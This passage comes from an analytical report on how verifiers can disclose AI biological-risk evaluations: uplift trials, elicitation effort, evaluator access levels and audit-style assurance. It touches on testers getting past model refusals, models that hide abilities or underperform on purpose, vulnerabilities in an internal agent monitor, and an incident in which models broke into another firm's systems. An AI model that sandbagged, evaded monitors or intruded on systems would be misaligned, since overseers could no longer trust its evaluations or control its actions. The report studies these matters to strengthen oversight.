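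A finding that a model didn't help novices goes out of date faster than a finding that one did. If a model from mid-2025 helped novices, a more capable successor without safeguards will probably help them at least as much, but if the older model didn't help, the successor still might. Zhang's result therefore remains useful evidence that such help is possible, while Active Site's is now weak reassurance. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That judgment doesn't contradict Active Site's trial, because it concerns more capable people than the trial's novices, but it does show how quickly the question had changed.

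The METR essay proposes a large trial about every six months, with cheaper benchmarks for the models released in between. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, but most of a trial's cost is fixed, so adding another model is fairly cheap. The essay describes the shortage of skilled staff as a bigger obstacle than money. It acknowledges that the plan works only if developers can tighten safeguards after a bad result. They can't do that once they have published a model's weights, the files that let anyone run it.

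Like SecureBio, Vaccaro and colleagues want to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. They would run a new trial when the prediction crossed a set limit. The idea is sensible, but the predictions would be rough for now because there are so few trials and their tasks differ so much. Meanwhile, a verifier could set a review date about six months after each negative result, and withdraw the result earlier if a new model scored much higher on related benchmarks.

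### Whether internet search is still a fair baseline

In 2025, Anthropic argued that trials should compare AI with the most easily accessible alternative, which it took to be the internet. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so people can get help from a model without choosing to. Active Site blocked these answers, and Zhang's team told participants to turn them off, to keep the baseline free of AI. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card measures uplift against the tools available in 2023.

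Even when a study bars its comparison group from using AI, some people may use it anyway. Four people in Active Site's internet group admitted to occasionally using AI tools. Excluding them changed none of the conclusions, but if many people in a comparison group secretly used AI, the measured uplift would be too small.

An AI-free baseline is artificial, but it shows how much AI has added in total, and researchers can use it year after year. Comparing a new model with the AI tools people already have shows what its release adds. That is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to release it, but a series of such comparisons can hide a large total change. Suppose novices succeed 5% of the time without AI, and 8%, 12% and 18% of the time with three successive models. Each model raises the success rate by a factor of only 1.5 or 1.6, so each developer can truthfully report a modest increase,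 even though the three models together have raised the rate by a factor of 3.6.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report*, published in November 2026, is an example of the newer approach. Beam is a model with public weights, and the company compared ten people who used it with ten who used another AI model rather than internet search. One participant accounted for about 85% of one group's total score. Without that person, the group's average would have fallen by more than four-fifths, so the average is a poor guide to how a typical user would score.

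The best design would have three groups: one using the internet without AI, one using existing AI tools, and one using the new model. If a verifier can run only two groups, it should compare the new model with the internet without AI, because later trials can then build on the result. The case for comparing the new model with existing models is stronger if it is open-weight, because the developer can't reverse the release, but the verifier should still disclose how the existing models compare with internet search without AI.

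### Facts a verifier can publish without the task

Readers can judge a trial reasonably well from eight facts, none of which requires a description of the task.

| Fact | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| Number of people in each group | A large effect among ten people may be luck |
| Their skill in biology and in using AI | Results for students may not apply to experts or complete beginners |
| Model, version, date and state of safeguards | A negative result may not apply to a newer or less restricted model |
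| Comparison group's tools | "Internet" may or may not include AI answers |
| Time allowed | Extra days can look like a better model |
| Main outcome and when the verifier fixed it | One trial can support several different headlines |
| Success rate in each group, and the difference with its interval | A ratio alone hides the starting point and the uncertainty |
| Dropouts in each group and how the verifier counted them | Leaving them out can favor one group |

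A precise description of the outcome could reveal the task. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that government AI institutes keep preregistered plans in secure archives and review them before trials begin. The public statement could then describe the outcome as "completed the whole task", and the institute could confirm that the plan hadn't changed.

With the invented figures from earlier, a complete statement might read:

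> In March 2027 we randomly assigned 200 adults to work with Model X and the internet, or with the internet alone. None had laboratory experience, and most had used chatbots. We tested the February version of Model X with safeguards off, and blocked AI answers for the internet-only group. Everyone had 40 hours. Before the trial, we chose completion of the whole task as our main outcome. Of the 100 people with the model, 18 succeeded, compared with 10 of the 100 without it, a difference of 8 percentage points (95% interval −1.6 to 17.6). Six people with the model and nine without it dropped out, and we counted them as failures.

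An attacker would learn from this only that Model X may help with an unspecified laboratory task. Another verifier with access to the plan and the model could repeat the trial.

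## Disclosing how hard the testers tried, who they were and what access they had

Testers can show that a model is able to do a dangerous task by getting it to do so, but a failure is harder to interpret. The model may lack the ability, or the testers may have worded their requests badly, overlooked a useful answer or left a safeguard switched on. Such factors largely determine how often a test would miss a dangerous model, so a finding of low capability means little to readers who don't know them.

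### How hard the testers tried

Elicitation ranges from rewording a question to connecting the model to scientific databases or training it further. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of AI institutes in nine countries and the European Union, warns that testers who neglect elicitation risk significantly misjudging what a model can do. It cites research by the UK's AISI, which found that models succeeded at hacking tasks more often when testers gave them larger computing budgets. McCaslin and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that a single technique, such as training a model to use tools, could make it rival a significantly larger one.

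Comparable figures for biology are hard to find. Developers could supply them by reporting scores at several levels of effort, and the STREAM standard includes an invented example. In it, a model averages 47% with standard methods and 53% with better supporting software. It reaches 64% when it also has more time and testers count the best of five answers. Such a table shows readers how much effort affects the model's score without giving attackers any prompts.

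Refusals can distort a score just as much. Suppose a model refuses 30 out of 100 questions and answers 42 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 42% if testers count refusals as failures and 60% if they exclude them. Readers who know the number of refusals can work out both scores.

Testers often use a version of the model without trained refusals, but removing refusals can damage the model. McCaslin and colleagues note that on two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests, a model with its safeguards scored higher than the version without them. A verifier should therefore test both versions and report both scores.

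Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on particular questions, the score overstates how well it would do on new ones. NAAIMES calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that testers develop their methods on 70% to 80% of the questions and report only the score on the rest. On a secret test with 40 questions, that would leave 8 to 12 for the final score, so the confidence interval would be very wide. An attestation should therefore state how many questions the testers held back.

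A verifier can disclose all of this without revealing a technique. It can publish the hours its staff spent, the attempts allowed per task, the broad categories of tools, how many times the model refused and whether anyone trained the model further.

### Who the testers were

Experts can disagree completely about the same model, as the three chemists who rated Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic did. If the company had recruited only the least impressed of them, it might have reported that the model was no better than a textbook.

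Testers' skill in using models matters as well as their knowledge of biology. In Zhang's trial, models working alone often beat the novices who were using them, so a verifier who judged those models by the novices' results would have underestimated them. In a report on third-party assessment, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) observes that the results of attempts to break safeguards depend heavily on the tester's skill and creativity, and that few people combine rigorous elicitation skills with deep knowledge of a field. A panel of distinguished virologists who had hardly used a chatbot could easily miss what a model can do.

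Experts can also make a model look more useful than a beginner would find it, because they notice its mistakes and ask better follow-up questions. The right testers therefore depend on the threat. A claim about novices needs evidence from novices, and a claim that a model can't help specialists needs evidence from specialists who have tried hard to get useful help from it.

A negative result is worth more when more testers took part. Suppose, for illustration, that each expert has a 30% chance of finding a dangerous ability. One expert would miss it 70% of the time, two working independently would both miss it 49% of the time, and five would all miss it 17% of the time. OpenAI invited two experts to look for new biological threats with GPT-6.2 Astra. Experts who trained in the same laboratory would probably overlook the same things, so adding them would help less than this calculation implies.

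A verifier can disclose how many testers it used, their qualifications, their experience with AI models and the hours they worked, without naming anyone. It should list their specialties in the same broad categories every time, because an unusually narrow category could hint at which subject caused concern.

### What access the testers had

SecureBio's refusal test on GPT-6.2 Astra shows how much the version of a model can matter. A verifier could have accurately reported a refusal rate of 2.1% for the first version without classifiers, or 100% for the versions with full production safeguards, and readers who didn't know which version was tested would have drawn opposite conclusions.

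A verifier may unknowingly test a degraded version of a model. NAAIMES warns that technical faults or a provider's settings can cause this in ways that don't show up in overall scores. It advises evaluators to check that early results roughly match the developer's published scores. A verifier can report this check in one sentence.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) proposes three levels for describing what outside evaluators receive. Each level combines access to the model, information about it and time.

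| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1, "black-box" | Questions and answers only, but with the model's written reasoning and versions without safeguards | Topics covered in training; the developer's standing instructions to the model; assertions about internal tests; how the safeguards work | At least 20 business days |
| AL2, "grey-box" | Also further training on the evaluator's own data, the probabilities behind the model's choice of words, and the classifiers' responses | Also detailed methods of internal tests and the model's settings in public use | At least 20 business days |
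| AL3, "white-box" | Also the model's internal calculations and full access to the classifiers | Also a breakdown of the training data, and full reports and transcripts of internal tests | More than 20 business days |

The case for deeper access is that testers who can only question a model will see a tiny fraction of what it might do. Training the model on new data can bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. With access to its internal calculations, testers can look for signs that it is underperforming on purpose. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* argues that black-box tests cannot reliably detect suppressed abilities or hazardous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove properly.

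Developers may resist giving evaluators deep access because evaluators could leak trade secrets or details that would help attackers get past the safeguards, and because supervising them takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think that companies can manage these risks with secure connections, confidentiality agreements and temporary accounts, and can already offer AL2. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box access on a closed model. Regulators may get more access. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft EU rules would give evaluators acting for the European Commission access to a model's weights and to everything the developer's own employees can use.

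The 20 days come from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats that length as appropriate for most evaluations. Evaluators often get less. Outside evaluators had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. SecureBio had 15 weekdays with GPT-6.2 Astra, counting the days of first access and final report, and had the launch candidates for only six of them. Evaluators with less than about three weeks can usually find obvious problems but lack the time to design new tests or rerun failed ones.

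Evaluators also depend on what the developer chooses to tell them. In one case, OpenAI attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR was then in much the same position as the public, relying on a statement about evidence it hadn't seen.

The levels are convenient shorthand, but a single label can hide a weakness. A developer might provide white-box access for only three days, or allow a month of testing while disclosing nothing about its own results. Charnock and colleagues accept that companies may offer different levels of model access, information and time, so an attestation should describe each separately. It should also state what the verifier actually used, because permission to train a model further doesn't strengthen a negative result if the verifier never had time to do it.

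### AEF-1 and SecureBio's principles

In late 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum released AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. SecureBio, which helped write the standard, has published principles explaining how it meets each part.

AEF-1 requires "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Charnock and colleagues report that it also recommends giving evaluators relevant information about training, internal test results and known vulnerabilities. If customers can train a model further, evaluators should be able to as well. SecureBio requests versions close to the one the public will use, and versions without filters or safety training. It promises to disclose which versions it had for each test, and to say publicly if its access was inadequate.

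"Sufficient" is vague, and a developer can turn down a request. But the promise to report inadequate access is valuable because it lets readers infer from the absence of a warning that SecureBio considered its access adequate. If SecureBio published a report without such a warning and readers later learned that the developer had refused it something essential, they could fairly hold SecureBio responsible.

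Under its funding principles, SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment, accepts no money for other assessments, and discloses in every public report whether it was paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it doesn't let developers control its work through money or management. These rules prevent the crudest conflicts of interest, but they can't remove the incentive to stay on good terms with a company that may commission the next assessment or could stop providing early access. A verifier could help readers judge how strong that incentive is by publishing the rough share of its income that comes from the developers it assesses.

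SecureBio also chooses the methods, interprets the evidence and writes its own public report. Developers see the report before publication and can point out confidential business information for SecureBio to remove. This is a reasonable concession, but it gives developers a chance to argue about wording. SecureBio could reassure readers by stating how many changes developers requested and how many it accepted.

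The principles on methods commit SecureBio to listing the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the results, and the dates of its access. If it had too little access or time, it promises to explain how this probably affected its judgment of the risk.

SecureBio redacts material that is hazardous or protected intellectual property. To decide what is hazardous, it uses the list of restricted topics in its BioTIER refusal test, consults people from universities, civil society and government, or both. Developers have no authority to remove results to hide poor performance or unfavorable findings. If SecureBio redacts anything, it states whether the missing material affects its conclusions.

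That last commitment is especially useful because readers learn from it whether they are missing supporting detail or part of the argument. Another reviewer with access to the full report could also contradict SecureBio on this point. SecureBio could improve the commitment by marking each redaction as hazardous or commercial, since danger is a much stronger reason for secrecy.

The principles are weaker on whether a report appears at all. SecureBio promises to publish its own report or statement alongside the developer's "where public disclosure is appropriate", which lets it choose when to stay silent. It does commit to publishing corrections when it finds errors or changes its mind, and to keeping a dated log of changes to the principles.

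### What the developers' association expects from outside assessors

The Frontier Model Forum describes the same relationship from the companies' side. Its report shows that "a third party assessed the model" can refer to very different kinds of work.

An assessor may check the developer's existing work by rerunning its tests, examining whether they measure the right thing, or checking whether the conclusions follow from the results. Only rerunning the tests requires the assessor to use the model. A review of documents can expose bad reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence for danger as evidence of safety, but it can't uncover an ability that the developer's testers missed.

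In what the Forum calls a robustness assessment, outsiders apply their own methods or try to break the safeguards. This provides much better evidence for a negative finding, because a different team using different methods is less likely to repeat the developer's mistakes. Outside specialists may instead supplement the company's staff, for example by designing a test for the company to use. Their expertise can improve the result, but their involvement isn't an independent check.

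An attestation should state what kind of work the assessor did. If an institute only read the developer's report, "reviewed" is accurate, but many readers will assume the institute tested the model.

The Forum wants assessors to receive only the information necessary, with training data and model weights protected. Charnock and colleagues would give them considerably more. The disagreement is partly about whom a mistake would harm, since a leak harms the developer first and a missed danger mostly harms other people. The Forum represents the companies that would have to open their systems, so its view of what is necessary deserves some skepticism, although its concern about security is legitimate.

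### The dispute over publishing elicitation methods

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to describe elicitation in detail, including how they designed their prompts, the limits on time and computing, and any data they used for further training. They argue that outsiders can rarely verify that testers drew out a model's full capabilities, so outsiders need enough detail to judge for themselves. Readers can't tell from a phrase such as "custom fine-tuning" whether the training was any good. Publication also lets other evaluators find mistakes and copy methods that work.

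Others worry that attackers could use the same details to get more from a model. ISED favors transparency by default but warns that full disclosure of misuse tests could give the public step-by-step instructions for attacking the models. It would share descriptions of successful attacks on safeguards only with developers and trusted bodies such as government institutes. The Frontier Model Forum's reporting tiers likewise keep techniques for enhancing a model away from the public.

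Governments have not settled what evaluators should disclose. In February 2026, UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reported agreement within NAAIMES that evaluators should communicate their methods so that others can replicate the results, but it listed what they should and should not share as an open question. NAAIMES's guidance in July told evaluators to document any methods they used to get past safeguards, which does not necessarily mean publishing them.

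The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because "elicitation methods" covers both harmless and dangerous information. Serious chatbot users already know that web search and repeated attempts can help, so an attacker learns nothing from reading that testers used them. But an attacker could use a prompt that reliably defeats a model's safeguards, or a training dataset that makes the model much better at one hazardous task. STREAM itself lets developers keep such details from the public.

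The danger also depends on whether the developer can respond. A company that runs a model on its own computers can block a technique after learning about it, but if the model's weights are public, people can keep using the technique on their own copies. Verifiers should publish general methods for both kinds of model, but for open-weight models they should be especially reluctant to reveal anything specific to a dangerous task.

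### Reporting effort but not technique

One compromise is to publish how much work the testers did and keep their techniques private. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a team spent 240 person-hours over six weeks on 47 ways of getting around trained refusals, along with other methods. The team then spent 12 more hours on a test where the model kept refusing. These details show readers that the attempt was serious without letting attackers reproduce any of it.

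Person-hours measure how long testers worked, not how skilled they were, and a count of techniques can include many near-copies. Person-hours may also become less informative as testers use AI models to improve their prompts automatically, since a few hours of staff time could then produce thousands of attempts. The verifier should therefore also report computing budgets and the number of attempts.

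Reporting what the extra effort achieved would help even more. Suppose two teams each test the same model for 200 hours, with these hypothetical results.

| Person-hours so far | Team A's score | Team B's score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 30% | 30% |
| 100 | 43% | 36% |
| 150 | 46% | 43% |
| 200 | 46% | 50% |

Both teams could truthfully report 200 hours of work. In the last 50 hours, Team A's score didn't rise, while Team B's rose seven points and might have risen further with another week. Team B's score of 50% is therefore best read as a minimum. Although Team A's score had levelled off, Team B's result shows that Team A had run out of ideas before the model reached its limit.

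A verifier working alone can't know whether it is in Team A's position. It could test its skill by applying its usual methods to a harmless public benchmark and comparing its score with the best published result. Or a developer could train a model to conceal some harmless ability and see whether the verifier finds it. Either result would give the public some idea of how often the verifier misses things, without revealing its methods.

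Figures on effort can also help attackers. Attackers who read that testers broke a model's safeguards after six hours learn that a short attempt may succeed. The verifier can avoid this by setting the total testing hours in advance, publishing that total whatever the result, and telling only the developer how long the first success took. Scores that were still rising when testing ended carry a similar but smaller risk, because they suggest that more effort would help. For a hazardous task, the verifier could report only whether the score had leveled off, and do so for every model.

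The compromise works best if someone outside the team has seen the techniques. When developers can't demonstrate the quality of their elicitation without revealing sensitive details, STREAM asks for a third party's attestation that the work was rigorous. Readers would learn little from the word "rigorous" alone, so the reviewer could write that it spent 40 hours trying its own methods on the same model and raised the score by two points. Readers could then see roughly how much the original testers had missed. If a later team raised the score by 20 points, they would know that both the original testers and the reviewer had missed a great deal.

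## Levels of assurance borrowed from auditing

Accountants have long vouched for evidence that the public never sees. A company's auditor examines invoices, contracts and bank records, then gives shareholders a short signed opinion on the accounts. Shareholders can't check the records themselves, but published standards set out how much work the auditor must do and what wording fits the result. Readers of AI evaluations have no such standards to help them interpret a phrase like "we found no evidence".

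The closest model for AI is *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), a standard from the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) for checking things other than financial accounts, such as a sustainability report or a claim to have obeyed a law. *ISAE 3000* requires auditors to keep a file from which an experienced outsider could understand what they did and why they reached their conclusion. They ordinarily keep it for at least five years. Ordinary readers never see the file, but anyone with the power to open it could use it to show that an auditor had been careless.

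### Reasonable and limited assurance

Auditors plan their work around engagement risk, the risk of approving information that contains a material error. For reasonable assurance, the auditor does enough work to make this risk acceptably low and gives a positive opinion, such as "In our opinion, the entity has complied". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and concludes only that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest a material error.

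Engagement risk depends on the chances that an error arises, that the company's own checks miss it, and that the auditor misses it too. The IAASB treats these as matters of judgment rather than precise measurement, but invented figures can show how they combine. Suppose 20 out of 100 system cards would contain a serious error about biology, and the companies' checks correct half of those, leaving 10. If auditors catch 9 of the 10, they approve 91 system cards, and 1 of those (about 1%) is wrong. If they catch only 5, they approve 95, and 5 of those (about 5%) are wrong.

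Limited assurance can raise readers' confidence by barely more than a trivial amount, or by nearly as much as reasonable assurance does. The auditor may examine fewer items, rely more on asking staff and do little testing of the company's internal controls. Because the level varies so much, the auditor must summarize the work in the report and warn that the assurance is "substantially lower" than reasonable assurance. Auditors may also list procedures they left out.

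The criteria and the threshold for materiality are the same at both levels. The criteria are the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the information. An error or omission is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of people who rely on the information. An auditor giving limited assurance can do less work, but can't use vaguer criteria or ignore larger errors.

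An auditor who can't get enough evidence for reasonable assurance isn't allowed to switch to limited assurance for that reason. The auditor must instead qualify the conclusion with an "except for", decline to give one, or withdraw from the engagement. AI evaluators would do well to copy this rule. An evaluator that planned three weeks of testing and got only one can truthfully write that it found no evidence of serious uplift, and many readers will take that as a clean result. Under the auditors' rule, the evaluator's conclusion would have to disclose the lost testing time, or the evaluator would have to write that it couldn't reach a conclusion.

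### Checking a developer's result or producing a new one

An auditor can check a measurement someone else made, or make and report the measurement themselves. Accountants call the first an attestation engagement and the second a direct engagement, although either can lead to an attestation in the broader sense.

If a verifier checks a developer's test results, an error reaches the public only if both miss it. A verifier that runs its own tests may find more, but anyone else may not have checked its work. SecureBio's 61% for GPT-6.2 Astra on the virology exam was a direct measurement of this kind.

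Under the IAASB's rules, a measurement made by the auditor doesn't become a checked one just because the company accepts responsibility for the figures. Similarly, if OpenAI had copied SecureBio's 61% into its own system card, readers would still have had only one measurement. An attestation should therefore make clear who produced each number and who, if anyone, checked it.

### Two levels in one report

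Different parts of a report can need different levels of assurance. ISAE 3000 already allows this, and so does ISSA 5000, a new standard for sustainability reports that takes effect in December 2026. The IAASB's *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025) lists 12 model reports for the new standard, two of which combine reasonable and limited assurance.

An AI verifier could also give different claims different levels of assurance. It might give reasonable assurance on an exam score it had reproduced, limited assurance on the developer's description of its safeguards, and none on how much an attacker would achieve. That would be more informative than a single verdict, which would have to be as weak as the least supported claim or else overstate the evidence.

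In one of the model reports, the auditor reaches a conclusion on a company's sustainability report but warns that some of the emissions estimates in it are highly uncertain. A verifier could attach a similar warning to an estimate of real-world biological risk.

Readers may not notice the levels, however. Low and Boo (2012), in *Do Contrasting Statements Improve Users' Understanding of Different Assurance Levels*, gave participants either a limited or a reasonable assurance report. Some reports included statements contrasting their amount of evidence and level of assurance with those of the other type. The researchers also measured how much participants knew about assurance.

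| Reports with a contrasting statement | Who could tell the levels apart |
|---|---|
| Neither type | Nobody, on the whole |
| Limited assurance only | Better-informed readers |
| Both types | Better-informed and less-informed readers |

The wording alone, "in our opinion" or "nothing has come to our attention", was evidently not enough. The rules at the time required the contrast only in limited assurance reports, and the 2013 version of ISAE 3000 kept that rule. Limiting the requirement this way seems a poor choice for AI, where most readers of a public statement will know nothing about assurance. A verifier should include the contrast in reports at both levels. Even then, readers who can tell which report is stronger may trust both too much.

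### How each level might read for a biology finding

Suppose a developer states that the best score its Model X can reach on a private biology exam is below 60%, even with safeguards off. Before testing, it chose 60% as the score that would suggest expert skill. (The example is invented.) A verifier giving reasonable assurance might write:

> In our opinion, the developer's statement that Model X scores below 60% is correct in all material respects. We counted an error as material if it would bring the score to 60% or more. We ran the whole exam on the release version, re-marked 200 of the 400 answers, and spent 15 working days trying to raise the score with our own methods. This was much more work than limited assurance requires. We did not assess whether the exam predicts real-world danger.

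With limited assurance, the statement might read:

> Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that Model X can score 60% or more on the exam, the level at which we would treat the error as material. We read the developer's test records, questioned three of its staff and re-marked 40 of the 400 answers. For reasonable assurance, we would also have run the model and tried to raise its score. We did neither, so our assurance is substantially lower. We did not assess whether the exam predicts real-world danger.

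The second verifier could finish in a few days without access to the model, but would catch only problems such as a marking error or a missing test run. Both statements give an attacker little beyond the developer's own claim. Another verifier could disprove either claim about the score by getting 65% from the same model.

Sample size matters a great deal when serious errors are rare. Suppose the developer also kept 400 conversations between experts and the model, and wrongly recorded four dangerous answers as harmless. A verifier who read 40 conversations at random would miss all four errors about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 6% of the time for one who read 200.

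### Where AI biology differs from accounting

Those sample statements work because the claim about Model X is narrow. The claim that a model would not significantly help a novice make a weapon is much harder to audit.

One difficulty is the lack of agreed criteria. The IAASB requires criteria that let different auditors reach reasonably consistent results, and it rules out vague descriptions of expectations. Anthropic's CB-2 threshold for novel weapons would probably not meet this standard, since the evidence on Claude Mythos 5.1 could have supported either verdict. Limited assurance wouldn't solve this, because its criteria must meet the same standard.

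An auditor can still cover the parts of a subject that have suitable criteria, if the report makes clear that it leaves out the rest. The numerical criteria in Amazon's threshold study come closer to what an auditor needs. An auditor could also use the STREAM standard to check how fully a system card describes its tests.

Sampling is a deeper problem. An auditor can draw a fair sample of invoices because the company has a list of them. The 400 conversations in the example are also listed, but nobody has a list of everything attackers might ask a model. An auditor can therefore use sampling to check whether a developer reported its tests accurately, but not to establish the most the model could do for someone who asked differently.

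Some safety questions do have records an auditor could sample. An auditor who compared a list of all Anthropic's traffic with a list of what its biological classifiers had screened would have had a good chance of noticing that the classifiers were not running on contractors' conversations. So auditing methods seem better suited to checking whether a developer's safeguards operated as promised than to judging how dangerous a model would be without them.

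It is also unclear what "material" should mean. An error of three percentage points hardly matters if a model scored 40% and the limit is 60%, but it matters a lot if the model scored 58%. Auditors already allow for this. In one of the IAASB's examples, the criteria permit an error rate of 10% and a test finds 9%, so the auditor may need to do more work. An AI evaluator could also do more work when a result falls just below a threshold.

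But materiality also depends on whose decisions the information affects. A regulator deciding whether to block a model may care about errors that would make no difference to a business choosing a chatbot. Until the field settles this, each verifier should state the smallest error it would treat as material, preferably before it sees the results.

### The proposed AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a scale made for AI companies. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) are based mainly on how much the auditor has to rely on the company's unverified claims.

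| Level | Time | Typical work | What it could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Test several versions of one system from outside; read selected documents; interview key staff | Abilities that need sophisticated elicitation; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Repeat some of the company's tests; interview staff across departments; confirm that the tested model is the one in use | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
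| AAL-3, high | Several years | Inspect all models from the inside; monitor training and releases continuously; examine any decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Verify the computing hardware; use several independent teams; inspect without warning | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The paper estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The upper two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. Many of them work for organizations that evaluate AI or promote auditing, so they have an interest in the idea, but they are open about its limits. They describe AAL-1 as the highest level reached in practice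 at the time and accept that some other fields would not count it as an audit.

Outside testing of biological risk, such as SecureBio's work on GPT-6.2 Astra, still seems to be at about AAL-1. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, September 2026) found that most outside evaluations still involved testing models through an external interface.

Two recent assessments went deeper, though neither concerned biology. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks testing part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which the company's models had broken into another firm's systems. The investigators couldn't question the model involved. The heads of both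 companies have since committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to employees'. If those evaluators also examined biological testing, they could check whether a developer had left out unfavorable results, which an outsider with access only to the model can't do.

Accountants' levels reflect how likely the conclusion is to be wrong for any reason, while a higher AAL mostly reduces the chance that the company has misled the auditor or that the auditor has looked at too little of the company. Even at AAL-4, an auditor could prove that a developer had hidden nothing and still not know whether a model's good exam score means it can help a beginner in a laboratory. For biology, a verifier should therefore report the quality of the tests separately from the AAL.

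The IAASB advises that readers need more assurance when the consequences of a wrong conclusion are worse, and that sometimes only reasonable assurance is enough to be meaningful. Few subjects call for reasonable assurance more than biological weapons, but current evaluators can seldom offer more than limited assurance.

### What Illinois will require

Illinois is the first US state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law on July 6, 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), a summary by the law firm Skadden, the act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the annual audits begin in 2028.

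The audits apply to developers that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which includes the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon and so contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The act excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so it has something like a built-in internet baseline.

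Auditors must have access to unredacted versions of the documents the developer publishes, though the developer can require them to read sensitive material on its premises or forbid them to take notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and explain the methods and the type of information reviewed. The lead auditor must sign it.

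Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. It must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is in use and for five years afterward, so investigators could later compare it with the redacted copy.

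The audit clause is a considerable improvement on voluntary checks, but it only tests whether developers comply with frameworks they write themselves. A company with a vague or undemanding framework could therefore pass while releasing a dangerous model. The clause also doesn't specify whether auditors must give reasonable or limited assurance. It calls for "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", a phrase that accountants associate with financial statements and that has no settled meaning for frontier AI. A finding that a developer "substantially complied" sounds like a positive opinion, but two auditors could do very different amounts of work before signing it.

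The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Court cases might eventually clarify what "material" means for biological risk. The ban does not cover statements by auditors.

### Whether audit language promises too much

Terms such as "audit" and "assurance" could make a weak evaluation look as dependable as a company's audited accounts. In *Limited vs reasonable assurance* (2024), published by ICAEW, a professional body for accountants, Paul Winrow of the firm Mazars warns that calling sustainability assurance an audit could create false expectations. Gill Spaul of Crowe Global adds that a positive opinion on a sustainability report doesn't mean the company is "incredibly green", only that it has reported appropriately. Similarly, a reader could easily mistake assurance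 that a system card is accurate for assurance that the model is safe.

The auditing terms also imply institutions that AI evaluation mostly lacks. ISAE 3000 presupposes a professional code of ethics, rules on independence and a firm with a quality control system. The IAASB warns that even a loose claim to have worked "by reference to ISAE 3000" may mislead readers. An AI evaluator that borrowed the standard's phrases without meeting its requirements could mislead them in much the same way.

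Verifiers arguably already benefit from borrowed authority. "Independent experts reviewed the model" sounds impressive but commits the experts to almost nothing. Auditors, by contrast, have to describe their work, name their criteria and admit when they can't reach a conclusion. If evaluators did the same, readers would have more reason to doubt a weak evaluation.

The reply supports borrowing auditors' habits but not their labels. Low and Boo's results suggest that labels do little to inform readers, and "reasonable assurance" would be misleading where no suitable criteria exist. In those cases, verifiers could borrow the more limited agreed-upon procedures report, in which an accountant carries out specified checks and reports the findings without an overall conclusion. A verifier might write that it had repeated 50 of the developer's tests and got a different result in two. The developer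 would help choose the checks, however, and could leave out the difficult ones, so the verifier should also publicly list any checks it proposed that the developer refused, in terms general enough not to reveal a hazard.

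## Vague reassurance: what "no meaningful uplift" can mean

Auditors' stock phrases have published definitions, but "no meaningful uplift" has none. A verifier can write it truthfully about very different results because it leaves five things open:

- who was using the model
- what task they were doing
- what they would have used instead
- which model they had, and whether its safeguards were on
- how large an improvement would count as meaningful

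Suppose a verifier sets 400 novices and 400 biology graduates the same task. Half of each group use Model Y, with its safeguards off, as well as the internet. The other half use only the internet. (All figures are invented.)

| Participants | Success with internet only | Success with Model Y | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 12 of 200 (6%) | 16 of 200 (8%) | 2 (−3.0 to 7.0) |
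| Graduates | 30 of 200 (15%) | 54 of 200 (27%) | 12 (4.1 to 19.9) |
| Everyone | 42 of 400 (10.5%) | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 7 (2.2 to 11.8) |

If the verifier is mainly worried about novices, it can report "no meaningful uplift", because the novices' results show no statistically significant difference. If it pools everyone, it can call the seven-point gain "mild uplift". It can also report "substantial uplift" because the graduates' success rate nearly doubled. Switching the safeguards on, or comparing Model Y with an older chatbot, would probably make the results look even more reassuring.

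### RAND's finding of no significant difference

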